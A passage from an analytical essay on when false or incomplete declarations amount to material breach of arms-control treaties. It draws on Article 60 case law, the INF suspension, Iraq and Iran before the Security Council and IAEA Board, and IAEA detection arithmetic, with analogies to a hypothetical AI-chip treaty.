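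The award is the clearest authority against the literal reading. Its test is stricter than the *Restatement*'s, because a breach can be significant and still leave the treaty able to achieve its purpose. The award may be less persuasive for other treaties, because the tribunal was deciding whether its own proceedings could continue, and replacing the arbitrator was an unusually direct remedy. Croatia did not accept the award.

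### Whether lesser breaches justify suspension

If small breaches are not material, a party might look for another way to suspend the treaty. Greece relied on an old principle of contract law, the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, under which one side may withhold performance while the other fails to perform. Greece argued that the principle covers breaches that are not material and requires no notice or prior proof. The International Court of Justice declined to decide whether the principle is part of international law, because Greece had not met even the conditions that Greece itself had set out for using it.

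Bruno Simma, who agreed with the result, thought the Court should have answered with an "unqualified 'no'". He considered Article 60 exhaustive, relying on the limits in Article 42, and doubted that it made sense to let states react to minor breaches with fewer safeguards than they need for serious ones. He also withdrew his 1970 argument for keeping a modest role for the principle. He noted that a domestic court can check whether the other side really failed to perform, while states often have no court to turn to. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Roucounas*, in the same case, took the opposite view and relied on the principle in the alternative.

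Simma has the better argument in the case of a verification treaty. If a party could withhold its own declaration, without notice, whenever it found a mistake in someone else's, the exchange of data might not survive the first few years. Simma also accepted that the injured party can take proportionate countermeasures against a breach that is not material, which removes much of the practical need for a literal reading of Article 60.

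### The suspension of the INF Treaty

Most treaty breaches never reach a court, and neither did the best-known recent suspension, that of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating it with a new cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's exit clause.

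Russia denied the breach and said the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres. It accused the United States of violating the treaty, notably with missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire banned cruise missiles. President Vladimir Putin announced the same day that Russia would suspend the treaty too. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019, and the treaty ended.

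The two governments disagreed about the facts far more than about the meaning of "material". If the missile could fly further than 500 kilometres, Russia had violated the treaty's main prohibition, which would probably be a material breach on either reading. Nobody had the authority to determine the missile's range. The sixty-day period was shorter than the normal notice period in Article 65, although the United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention.

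Whether a breach was material mattered less because of the exit clause, which required the United States to describe the extraordinary events that had led it to withdraw, but not to prove a breach. Under a similar clause, a party to a chip treaty could leave within months over a disputed chip count, whether or not the dispute involved a material breach.

### Whether intent is part of the test

Article 60 does not mention intent. An honest government can commit a material breach by violating an essential provision, and the other parties need not prove that it lied before they suspend the treaty. Repudiation is different because it normally involves a decision to reject the treaty.

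The phrase "deliberate and persistent" in the Namibia opinion is better read as a description of South Africa's conduct than as a requirement of intent. Intent is not sufficient either, since Slovenia's breach was not material even though its representative obviously meant to speak to the arbitrator.

Intent can still affect how serious a violation is. If a government told its ministry to leave 30,000 chips out of a declaration, the other parties would have reason to doubt every other figure the ministry has filed. Intent can therefore count under a test of severity, but not under the literal reading.

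### Inspection, data exchange and the single wrong entry

Provisions on inspection and data exchange will usually be essential in a treaty that limits something easy to hide. Few governments would accept a cap on chips without a way to check that their rivals were observing it, so these provisions are close to the Commission's example of an ancillary provision that induces a party to join. The argument is weaker where parties have other ways to check, as with missile silos, which are visible to satellites. It is stronger for chips because satellites can't count them inside a building.

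This does not make every line of a declaration essential. An article on declarations might require the number of chips, their location, their serial numbers and a telephone number for each data centre. A literal reader can avoid calling a wrong telephone number a material breach by treating the requirement to give one as a separate, inessential provision. But someone has to decide which details matter to the treaty's purpose, and this brings back much of the argument about severity that the literal reading was supposed to avoid.

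The number of wrong entries is a poor guide to whether a breach is material. One missing line in a list of data centres could conceal 200,000 chips, which is enough to defeat the purpose of a cap, and would probably be material on either reading. A hundred misspelt street names would not be material if inspectors could still find the buildings.

The two readings give different answers if the ministry declares 1,000,000 chips when the actual total is 1,030,000. On the literal reading, the breach is material as soon as the ministry files the figure, because the duty to declare the total is essential. On a test of severity, the answer depends on what the chips could do and whether the government let inspectors see them. If inspectors find all 30,000 undeclared chips in storage and the ministry corrects its figure, the treaty can still serve its purpose, and the reasoning in the Croatia–Slovenia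 award points against a material breach. If the government refuses to let inspectors see the chips, that refusal is a more serious violation than the original error.

The Security Council's findings that Iraq was in "material breach" are of only limited help in interpreting Article 60, because they concerned duties the Council itself had imposed. Negotiators can do better by defining material breach in the treaty itself. The Cotonou Agreement of 2000 between the European Union and African, Caribbean and Pacific states, for instance, named human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law as its essential elements. A chip treaty could name refused inspections and undeclared data centres above a certain size as material breaches, and give ministries a fixed period to correct lesser breaches.

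## How the Security Council and the IAEA Board judged false declarations

Courts have seldom ruled on false declarations, so most of the practice comes from two political bodies. The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of them with a veto, and can impose binding duties on a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites. Its 35-state Board of Governors decides whether a country has complied with its safeguards agreement, under which the country declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check it. Neither body has adopted a general test for how serious a wrong declaration must be, so governments must infer one from past cases.

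### Iraq's first declarations and Resolution 707

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq's first declarations, in April 1991, left out its uranium enrichment programme. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

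In *Resolution 707* (1991), the UN Security Council condemned Iraq's violations as a material breach of Resolution 687 and demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of its programmes, but gave no figure for what was missing. It also ordered Iraq to stop trying to conceal equipment, so its members evidently thought the omissions were deliberate. However, the Council based its finding of breach on Iraq's failure to disclose and cooperate, and did not require proof that Iraq had lied.

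Iraq later submitted several "full, final and complete" disclosures that were neither complete nor final. Until 1995, it denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme.

### The "and" in Resolution 1441

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which held that Iraq was still in material breach and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit an accurate and complete declaration. Under paragraph 4, "false statements or omissions" in the declaration, "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with" the resolution and cooperate fully, would be a further material breach.

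One can read the "and" in paragraph 4 cumulatively, so that a false declaration counts as a breach only if Iraq also fails to comply or cooperate. One can also read the paragraph as listing two separate breaches, much as a sign forbidding dogs and bicycles also forbids a dog without a bicycle.

Suppose Iraq had left one old warehouse out of its declaration by mistake and had opened it as soon as inspectors asked. This would not be a further material breach if paragraph 4 requires both an omission and a failure to cooperate. If either is enough, it would be a breach, because the paragraph sets no minimum size for an omission and does not mention intent.

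American government lawyers chose the list reading. The Justice Department's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), an opinion for the Vice President's counsel, concluded that false statements or omissions would be enough "by themselves". A United Nations press release on the resolution also dropped the "and", so under its wording any false statement or omission would count. The press release has no legal force, but it suggests that the list reading was not limited to Washington.

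The text gives some support to both sides. The drafters wrote "or" between "false statements" and "omissions", so they could have written it again before "failure" if they had meant that either a false declaration or a failure to comply was enough. But the same resolution required an accurate declaration, so a false one was already a failure to comply. On that argument, requiring both conditions makes little difference. Supporters of the cumulative reading can answer that the Council must have meant the second condition to add something, most plausibly obstruction of the inspectors.

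### What inspectors said of the December 2002 declaration

Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December, the same day as the Justice Department's opinion, and maintained that it no longer had any banned weapons. Hans Blix, head of the UN inspectorate for chemical and biological weapons and missiles (UNMOVIC), told the Council that the declaration mostly reprinted earlier documents and did little to settle the open questions.

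One of those questions arose from an Iraqi air force document, which indicated that Iraq had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. This left roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Blix warned against assuming that the missing agent still existed, though he could not rule it out. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported in January 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

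Neither man called the declaration a material breach. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, did so on 19 December, less than two weeks after Iraq submitted it.

### The dispute over who could declare the breach

*Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*, a note from the American Society of International Law, describes how the Council would handle a further breach by Iraq. Under paragraph 4 of the resolution, the breach would go to the Council "for assessment" in accordance with paragraphs 11 and 12. Paragraph 11 required the heads of the two inspectorates to report any interference or failure to disarm. Under paragraph 12, the Council would meet as soon as it received a report.

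When they voted, France, Russia and China said that the Council would take a position on the basis of the inspectors' report. The United States accepted that the Council would discuss any further breach, but said that the resolution did not stop a state from acting if the Council failed to act. The word "assessment" was compatible with both positions because it could mean that the Council would decide whether Iraq was in breach, or only that it would discuss what to do about a breach that paragraph 4 had already established.

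An earlier draft from the Security Council negotiations referred to "paragraph 11 or 12". The change to "and" slightly favours the French position, since it refers to both an inspectors' report and a Council meeting. However, paragraph 12 of the final text refers to reports under "paragraphs 4 or 11", which allows for a report from someone other than the inspectors.

In early 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain circulated a second draft resolution. According to the text published by CBS News, it noted both that Iraq's declaration contained false statements and omissions and that Iraq had failed to cooperate fully. The draft therefore also covered the cumulative reading, under which a further material breach required both. The sponsors abandoned it without a vote on 17 March, three days before the invasion began. Britain had already found for itself that Iraq was in further material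 breach. On 15 March, Tony Blair's office wrote to the Attorney General that this was the Prime Minister's "unequivocal view".

A treaty that defines a material breach should therefore specify who decides whether one has occurred. If it does not, the parties with the strongest views about the accused state will probably decide for themselves.

### What searchers found after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found some old munitions but no stockpiles. It also found that the Iraqi intelligence service had run small undeclared laboratories to test poisons and other chemicals.

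The declaration of December 2002 was therefore incomplete, but its central claim was broadly true. Iraq could not prove the claim, partly because it had destroyed the weapons without inspectors present and could not fully document the destruction. Several governments had wrongly treated gaps in its accounts as evidence of hidden weapons. Their mistake was understandable given Iraq's lies in the 1990s, and it suggests that even an accurate claim may not much help a state that has lied before.

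### How the IAEA Board reaches a finding of non-compliance

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the finding to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The article does not specify how serious a failure must be. In *Defining Noncompliance*, John Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, notes that the article's wording seems to cover a failure to observe any condition of the agreement. He thought this could not be the meaning, because safeguards cases would then fill the agendas of the Board and the Security Council.

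Under paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may also report a state if the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, even without proof that any has. Carlson suggests that Article XII.C suits clear cases, such as refusing inspections, while paragraph 19 also covers inconclusive ones.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who had previously run the IAEA's safeguards department, writes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that the Board need not make a formal finding even when the Director General has reported what is technically and legally non-compliance. Once the Board makes a finding, it must report it to the Security Council, but the Statute sets no deadline.

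### The cases compared

The figures for Egypt and for Iran's earlier case come from Goldschmidt, and those for South Korea and Libya come from the Director General's reports of the time.

| Case | What the state left undeclared | Approximate amounts | Period | Cooperation | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Enrichment and plutonium experiments, uranium metal production | 0.2 g of enriched uranium, 0.7 g of plutonium, 150 kg of natural uranium metal | About 1980 to 2000 | Disclosed the experiments in 2004 and gave access | "Serious concern" but no finding (2004) |
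| Egypt | Imported uranium and thorium, fuel rods, irradiation experiments | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds | More than 20 years, to 2003 | Cooperated once the IAEA asked | No finding (2005) |
| Libya | An enrichment programme and uranium imports | 1.7 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, among other material | Early 1980s to 2003 | Renounced the programme and gave unrestricted access | Non-compliance, reported "for information purposes only" (2004) |
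| Iran, earlier case | Enrichment and conversion experiments | 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride, 400 kg each of uranium tetrafluoride and dioxide, 30 kg of uranium metal | About 18 years, to 2003 | Concealment, then partial cooperation | Non-compliance (2005), reported in 2006 |
| Iran, later case | Material and activities at three sites | Unknown | To the early 2000s, with storage until 2018 | Failed to cooperate fully from 2019 | Non-compliance (2025), reported in 2026 |

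**South Korea.** Scientists at a state research institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers, some of it to 77 per cent, not far below weapons grade. The government told the IAEA in 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires wider disclosure. It insisted that it had neither known of nor authorised the experiments. Its ignorance was no legal excuse, but it seems to have made the Board more lenient. The Board also noted, in its chairman's summary, that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued.

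Egypt said it had been unsure what its agreement required for small research quantities, which is close to claiming an honest error. Its scientists had published some of the work, so it could hardly have been hiding all of it. Goldschmidt argued that if publication were an excuse, any state with a secret programme could publish something about it and later claim a minor reporting oversight. He also pointed out that some of the irradiation experiments dated from 1990 to 2003, so not all the failures were old.

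**Libya.** Libya had bought centrifuges and weapon design documents on the black market, and admitted to a weapons programme in December 2003. Its cooperation from then on did not prevent a finding of non-compliance, but it softened the consequences. The Security Council welcomed Libya's decision to give up the programme, and the United States dropped sanctions within months. By 2008 Libya had a seat on the Council. Reporting a state to the Council therefore need not lead to punishment.

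**Iran, 2003 to 2006.** The Director General reported in November 2003 that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities and breached its safeguards agreement. The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance then because Iran had just agreed to sign the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment, and Britain, France and Germany had indicated that this could settle the matter for the time being. The Board made the finding in September 2005, after Iran had resumed converting uranium, and reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. Since most of the facts about Iran's past declarations had been known since 2003, the timing of these decisions depended on the diplomacy.

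### Iran's second finding and the referral of 2026

The IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance in its resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. The case began with uranium particles found at sites Iran had never declared. The Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that the sites had been part of a structured programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 and then moved it to an unknown location.

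The Board could not say how much undeclared material there was, because nobody outside Iran knew whether it had been used up, mixed with declared stock or hidden. It based its finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and in time over the material, citing cleaned-up sites and inaccurate explanations. It also relied on the ground in paragraph 19, that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons.

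The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna replied that there was no evidence of diversion to military purposes. This does not answer the finding, since the Board did not claim to have proved diversion.

The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). The Board again put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran then refused them access to the bombed sites. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by June 2026 the Agency had been unable for a year to verify uranium that Iran had declared, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium.

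On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. In a joint statement with Iran, the two countries objected that the referral had no legal basis and politicised a technical matter.

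Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. His phrase nearly matches the wording of the force majeure test in the 2001 Articles. In November he argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, as Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported.

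The plea may have some force for a bombed site during a war, but it is weaker for the rest of Iran's duties. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council on 27 October that Iran had also withheld information and access for sites that were not attacked, apart from the Bushehr power reactor. Air strikes do not obviously prevent a government from stating where it believes its uranium is. Attacks that began on 13 June 2025 also cannot excuse the failures the Board had identified the day before.

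### Whether the outcomes follow a principle

Quantity does not explain the decisions. The amounts in the table for South Korea, Egypt and Iran's earlier case are far below a "significant quantity", the IAEA's approximate amount for one explosive device. Goldschmidt saw no reason to dismiss Egypt's 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride as minor when the Board had not treated Iran's 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride as trivial. The comparison is a little unfair, because Iran had fed its material into centrifuges to test them, and what a state does with material can matter more than its weight.

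Carlson thinks a principle does exist. He would reserve "non-compliance" for breaches with actual or potential significance for making weapons. In his view, the Board should ask whether material went to weapons or to an unknown purpose, whether there was a pattern of breaches, whether the state meant to scale up, and whether it obstructed inspectors. He distinguishes deliberate failures from inadvertent ones by checking for falsehoods and concealment, and for work on enrichment or reprocessing, the two routes to weapons material.

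He tested his factors on seven cases by adding Iraq, North Korea and Romania, all of which the Board had found in non-compliance. The intention to scale up was present in all five cases with a finding and absent in the other two, South Korea and Egypt. The same is true of a programme with possible weapons-related elements, if one counts Romania's, which was only planned. Undeclared production of weapons-usable material was present in all seven cases, so it doesn't explain why the outcomes differed. Obstruction was absent in Romania and Libya, but the Board still found both in non-compliance.

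A list of factors drawn up after the decisions will tend to fit them, and the Board may have judged a state's intentions partly by how much it trusted the government. The Board's later finding against Syria, in 2011, is a fairer test. It fits the list well because Syria had built a reactor in secret and then obstructed the investigation.

Goldschmidt accepts that neither South Korea nor Egypt showed signs of military involvement or a policy of concealment, although he thinks some of South Korea's early actions could be interpreted as attempts to hide past failures. But he argues that both were plainly in non-compliance, and that the Board had partly political reasons for not saying so. South Korea was then taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were far worse. He thinks the Board also wanted to avoid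 putting Egypt in the same category as Iran.

Goldschmidt thought these omissions were harmful because Iran exploited the inconsistency. Iran argued that its own referral in 2006 had no legal basis because inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance". Goldschmidt replied that the report on Libya had not used it either.

He proposed that the Board treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the report said otherwise. The Board could send mild cases to the Security Council for information only, as it did with Libya. Carlson called this rigid and feared that it would trivialise non-compliance. He said that exercising judgment does not have to mean playing politics.

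They disagree largely about when to consider gravity. Goldschmidt would record every significant failure and then grade the response, as the law of state responsibility does with breaches. Carlson would grade the failure first, much as Article 60 does with material breach. Goldschmidt's approach makes it harder for a friendly government to escape a finding. But it depends on other states believing that a report "for information" is harmless, and few governments that had made a clerical error would want to rely on that.

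Carlson concedes that politics affected the timing. He writes that Iran's non-compliance was clear in 2003 and that the Board delayed its finding because it feared Iran might stop cooperating or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The record probably shows that concealment and a plausible weapons purpose determined which states were at risk of a finding, and that the Board chose when to make it for diplomatic reasons.

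Carlson's standard of proof is also much lower than a court's. He would decide on the balance of probabilities and presume that a state that deliberately left material undeclared did not intend it for peaceful use. The state would then have to show otherwise by cooperating. An inspectorate that waited for the kind of proof the International Court of Justice demanded in *Bosnia v. Serbia* could not give warning in time.

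### Whether a safeguards breach also breaches the treaty

Experts disagree about whether a state that breaches its safeguards agreement also breaches the NPT itself. Carlson says it does, because Article III of the treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) argues that the treaty only obliges these states to conclude an agreement with the IAEA, and that this agreement then governs everything else. Carnegie's *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009) reports that the analyst James Acton found no consensus and urged governments to agree that a safeguards breach is also a treaty breach.

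In Resolution 707, the Security Council said that Iraq's non-compliance with its safeguards agreement violated its commitments under the NPT, which supports Carlson. This matters because only a breach of the treaty itself can justify suspending it. If a chip treaty left the rules on declarations to separate agreements with an inspectorate, a state could lie to the inspectors and still claim to have kept the treaty. A single clause making a breach of the inspection agreement a breach of the treaty would rule out that claim.

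## Numerical thresholds for significance in nuclear verification

IAEA inspectors plan their work around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of one explosive device cannot be excluded. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. Inspectors use this figure to determine how large a loss they should be able to detect, not how much a government may leave out of its reports, and the IAEA's Board did not decide its non-compliance cases by the weight of material involved. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 came closer to giving states an allowance, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, accidental overshoots of its limit on explosive yield per year would not be violations.

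### The IAEA's detection goals

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the model for most safeguards agreements. It defines the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities, but does not specify how much is significant, how soon is timely, or how certain detection should be. The IAEA set those numbers itself. The quantities below come from the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, and the timeliness goals from the 2001 edition.

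| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months if it is in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month, or three months if it is in irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months if it is in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | One year |
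| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

The timeliness goals depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. Low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months, because the state would have to enrich it further.

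A one-month goal is longer than the estimated time to turn metal into weapon parts, so a state that had prepared everything else could finish the parts before the next scheduled check. The 2001 goals were defaults, and the IAEA could allow longer periods in states where it had concluded there was no undeclared material. It now draws up a separate plan for each state and uses detection time to decide how often to inspect.

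The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 90, 50 or 20 per cent, which it calls high, medium and low. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. Someone who wants 8 kilograms has to empty four cans. The number of cans to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of cans, D is the number emptied, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors must check 44. For a 20 per cent chance they need to check only six. The formula assumes that an inspector who picks an empty can will always notice.

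### Material unaccounted for

That assumption is reasonable for cans but not for a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium. Much of the plutonium there is in liquids and powders, so the operator has to estimate the amount from volumes, weights and samples.

At the end of each accounting period, the operator takes stock and compares the result with the books. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

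MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

For example, if a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900, its books show 600 kilograms. If the operator measures only 560, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kilograms. The plant may have lost nothing, because the starting stock, receipts, shipments and final stock are all measured, and each measurement could be slightly wrong. MUF can even be negative, when the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

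According to the IAEA, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero where the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies. A gap there indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake. AI chips are more like fuel assemblies than plutonium solution because they can be counted. A ministry that is 30,000 chips short may have poor records, but it cannot attribute the shortfall to measurement error.

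Where the material is in bulk, inspectors need to know how large a gap measurement error alone would usually produce. This is the standard error of MUF, or σ, which the IAEA calculates by combining the uncertainties in the four figures. For planning, the IAEA also has expected values from the 1970s that it considers achievable in normal operation: 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for making plutonium fuel and 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing.

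### What a 1 per cent error can hide

A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. With a 1 per cent error, σ is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The inspectors must first decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If the alarm level is too low, they will keep accusing honest operators. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years in which nothing is missing, and the errors are normally distributed, the alarm level is 1.645σ, or about 132 kilograms.

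A real loss of 132 kilograms would trigger that alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the apparent gap as to widen it. For inspectors to miss a real loss only 5 per cent of the time, the loss must be another 1.645σ larger. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3σ, or 263 kilograms, which is about 33 significant quantities.

The loss of a single significant quantity would be almost undetectable. The chance of an alarm is 5 per cent without any diversion and about 6 per cent if someone removes 8 kilograms over the year. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms reliably by this method, the plant would need an error of about 0.03 per cent, rather than the expected 1 per cent.

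Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) said that Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho could produce 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and warned that inspectors would be unable to detect the loss of tens of kilograms. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but its warning is arithmetically sound if inspectors rely on annual accounts alone.

The criticism predates Rokkasho. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* traces it to a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on plants that handle material in bulk. Others were more optimistic, including J. E. Lovett, whose article *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective* appeared in an American Physical Society newsletter the same year.

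Closing the accounts more often can improve detection. In a single month the plant handles about 667 kilograms, so a 1 per cent error is under 7 kilograms and the detectable loss falls to about 22 kilograms. That is nearly three significant quantities, compared with 33 under annual accounting. The improvement is smaller against a thief who takes a little every month. Random errors partly cancel out over twelve months, but a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error each time, so repeating the measurement does not reduce it.

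Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA also uses containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, to complement accounting, which is the fundamental measure. A camera may record someone carrying out a container even if the loss is too small to show up in the accounts. The figure of 33 significant quantities is therefore the limit of accounting alone under simple assumptions, and a state could not be sure of stealing that much undetected.

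The accounts are nevertheless weakest where knowing intent would be most useful. In what the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF", a state removes plutonium and lets the loss appear in its accounts as part of the normal gap, without having to falsify any entry. An honest operator with poor instruments can produce a 100-kilogram gap that looks exactly the same.

### Whether 8 kilograms is too high

Critics also object to the significant quantity itself. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and later designs can use less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If 4 kilograms is enough for a bomb, a system designed to detect losses of 8 kilograms could miss the loss of enough plutonium to make one.

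The main technical reply is that the IAEA's significant quantity includes unavoidable losses in converting and machining the metal, and is not meant to be the smallest amount that could explode. A state might have to divert 8 kilograms to end up with a bomb containing less. This reply is fair for a state making its first weapon, but weaker for one with experienced designers and an efficient workshop.

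The other reply is about cost, since Moore estimates that halving the figure for plutonium would require inspecting about twice as often. He describes the Agency as chronically underfunded, so any change becomes a political dispute among its members. Sampling would also increase. In the store of 100 cans, a thief who needs only 4 kilograms has to empty two cans instead of four, so inspectors must check 69 cans rather than 44 for the same 90 per cent chance of finding an emptied one.

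Cost has no bearing on whether 8 kilograms is the right estimate of what a bomb requires, and Moore himself says that any gap left by the present values needs continual review. But a lower figure would do little to improve detection at large reprocessing plants. If the figure were halved to 4 kilograms, the smallest loss that annual accounts could reliably detect at the 8,000-kilogram plant would still be 263 kilograms, counted as 66 significant quantities instead of 33. Better measurements and more frequent accounts would help more.

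### Why small omissions are still breaches

A state must report nuclear material whether or not the amount is significant. Under INFCIRC/153, its initial report to the IAEA must cover all the material subject to safeguards. Later reports must record the amount of material unaccounted for and any changes in the stock, with changes normally reported within 30 days of the end of the month. The state may combine small amounts, such as laboratory samples, into one entry, but it must still include them.

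Under the agreement, the Agency exempts some material, but only if the state asks. The limit for plutonium and enriched uranium is 1 kilogram in total, with the uranium weighted by enrichment. That is an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium. The limits for natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium are 10, 20 and 20 tonnes, the same as their significant quantities. A government with 5 tonnes of natural uranium could therefore obtain an exemption, but it would be in breach if it did not declare the uranium.

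The IAEA defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement, without specifying an amount of nuclear material. In 2001 the agency classified a difference of one significant quantity or more as a possible anomaly, meaning that it might result from diversion and that inspectors had to resolve it. A smaller difference still counted as a discrepancy.

Honest measurement error does not necessarily put a state in breach. If an operator measures 560 kilograms by an acceptable method and reports 560, the report can be correct even though the true amount is 570. The agreement requires good measurement, an estimate of its uncertainty, and disclosure of the gap, and it lets the state correct its reports later. This is more forgiving than a duty to state the true amount, but it doesn't cover a laboratory that went unmeasured because the government did not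 list it.

Some duties have their own threshold. A state must send a special report without delay if unusual circumstances suggest a loss above a limit agreed with the Agency. A smaller loss does not require a special report but must still appear in the ordinary accounts.

### The test ban and its allowance for mistakes

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty bans underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests everywhere else. The limit is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb but far below the yields of the largest tests, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts at 15,000 kilotons for the United States and about 50,000 for the Soviet Union.

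The yield limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was a political choice. In *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the former Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) recalls that the delegations left the number blank in their draft for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to settle at their Moscow summit in the summer of 1974.

A weapon designer cannot predict a new device's yield exactly, so a test planned at 140 kilotons might produce 155. The two governments discussed this problem in 1974 and 1976 and recorded an understanding that both would try to comply fully, but that neither would treat "one or two slight, unintended breaches" in a year as violating the treaty. Such breaches would still be "a cause for concern", and either side could ask for consultations.

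The understanding is not in the treaty itself, but according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, it was among the documents that went to the US Senate with the treaty. It can still matter legally, because the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation give weight to agreements between all the parties about a treaty's meaning. It also would have been hard for an American president to call a single accidental test at 155 kilotons a violation after telling the Senate that such a test would not be one.

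Unlike the IAEA's significant quantity, the test ban allowance affects whether a state has violated its treaty. A test that meets the allowance's conditions is not a violation, whereas a state that hides 5 kilograms of plutonium has breached its safeguards agreement even though the amount is below the detection goal. The allowance also depends on intent. A test designed for 140 kilotons that accidentally reached 160 might qualify, but one designed for 160 would not.

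Its wording left room for argument because the governments did not define "slight" or say whether the limit was one breach a year or two. The other side would also find it hard to prove what yield the designers had intended. The duty to consult on request was probably the most useful part, because it let the testing state show its calculations before anyone accused it.

### Why a lawful test could appear to break the limit

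The understanding covered errors in predicting a yield, not errors in measuring it from abroad. Measurement caused far more trouble.

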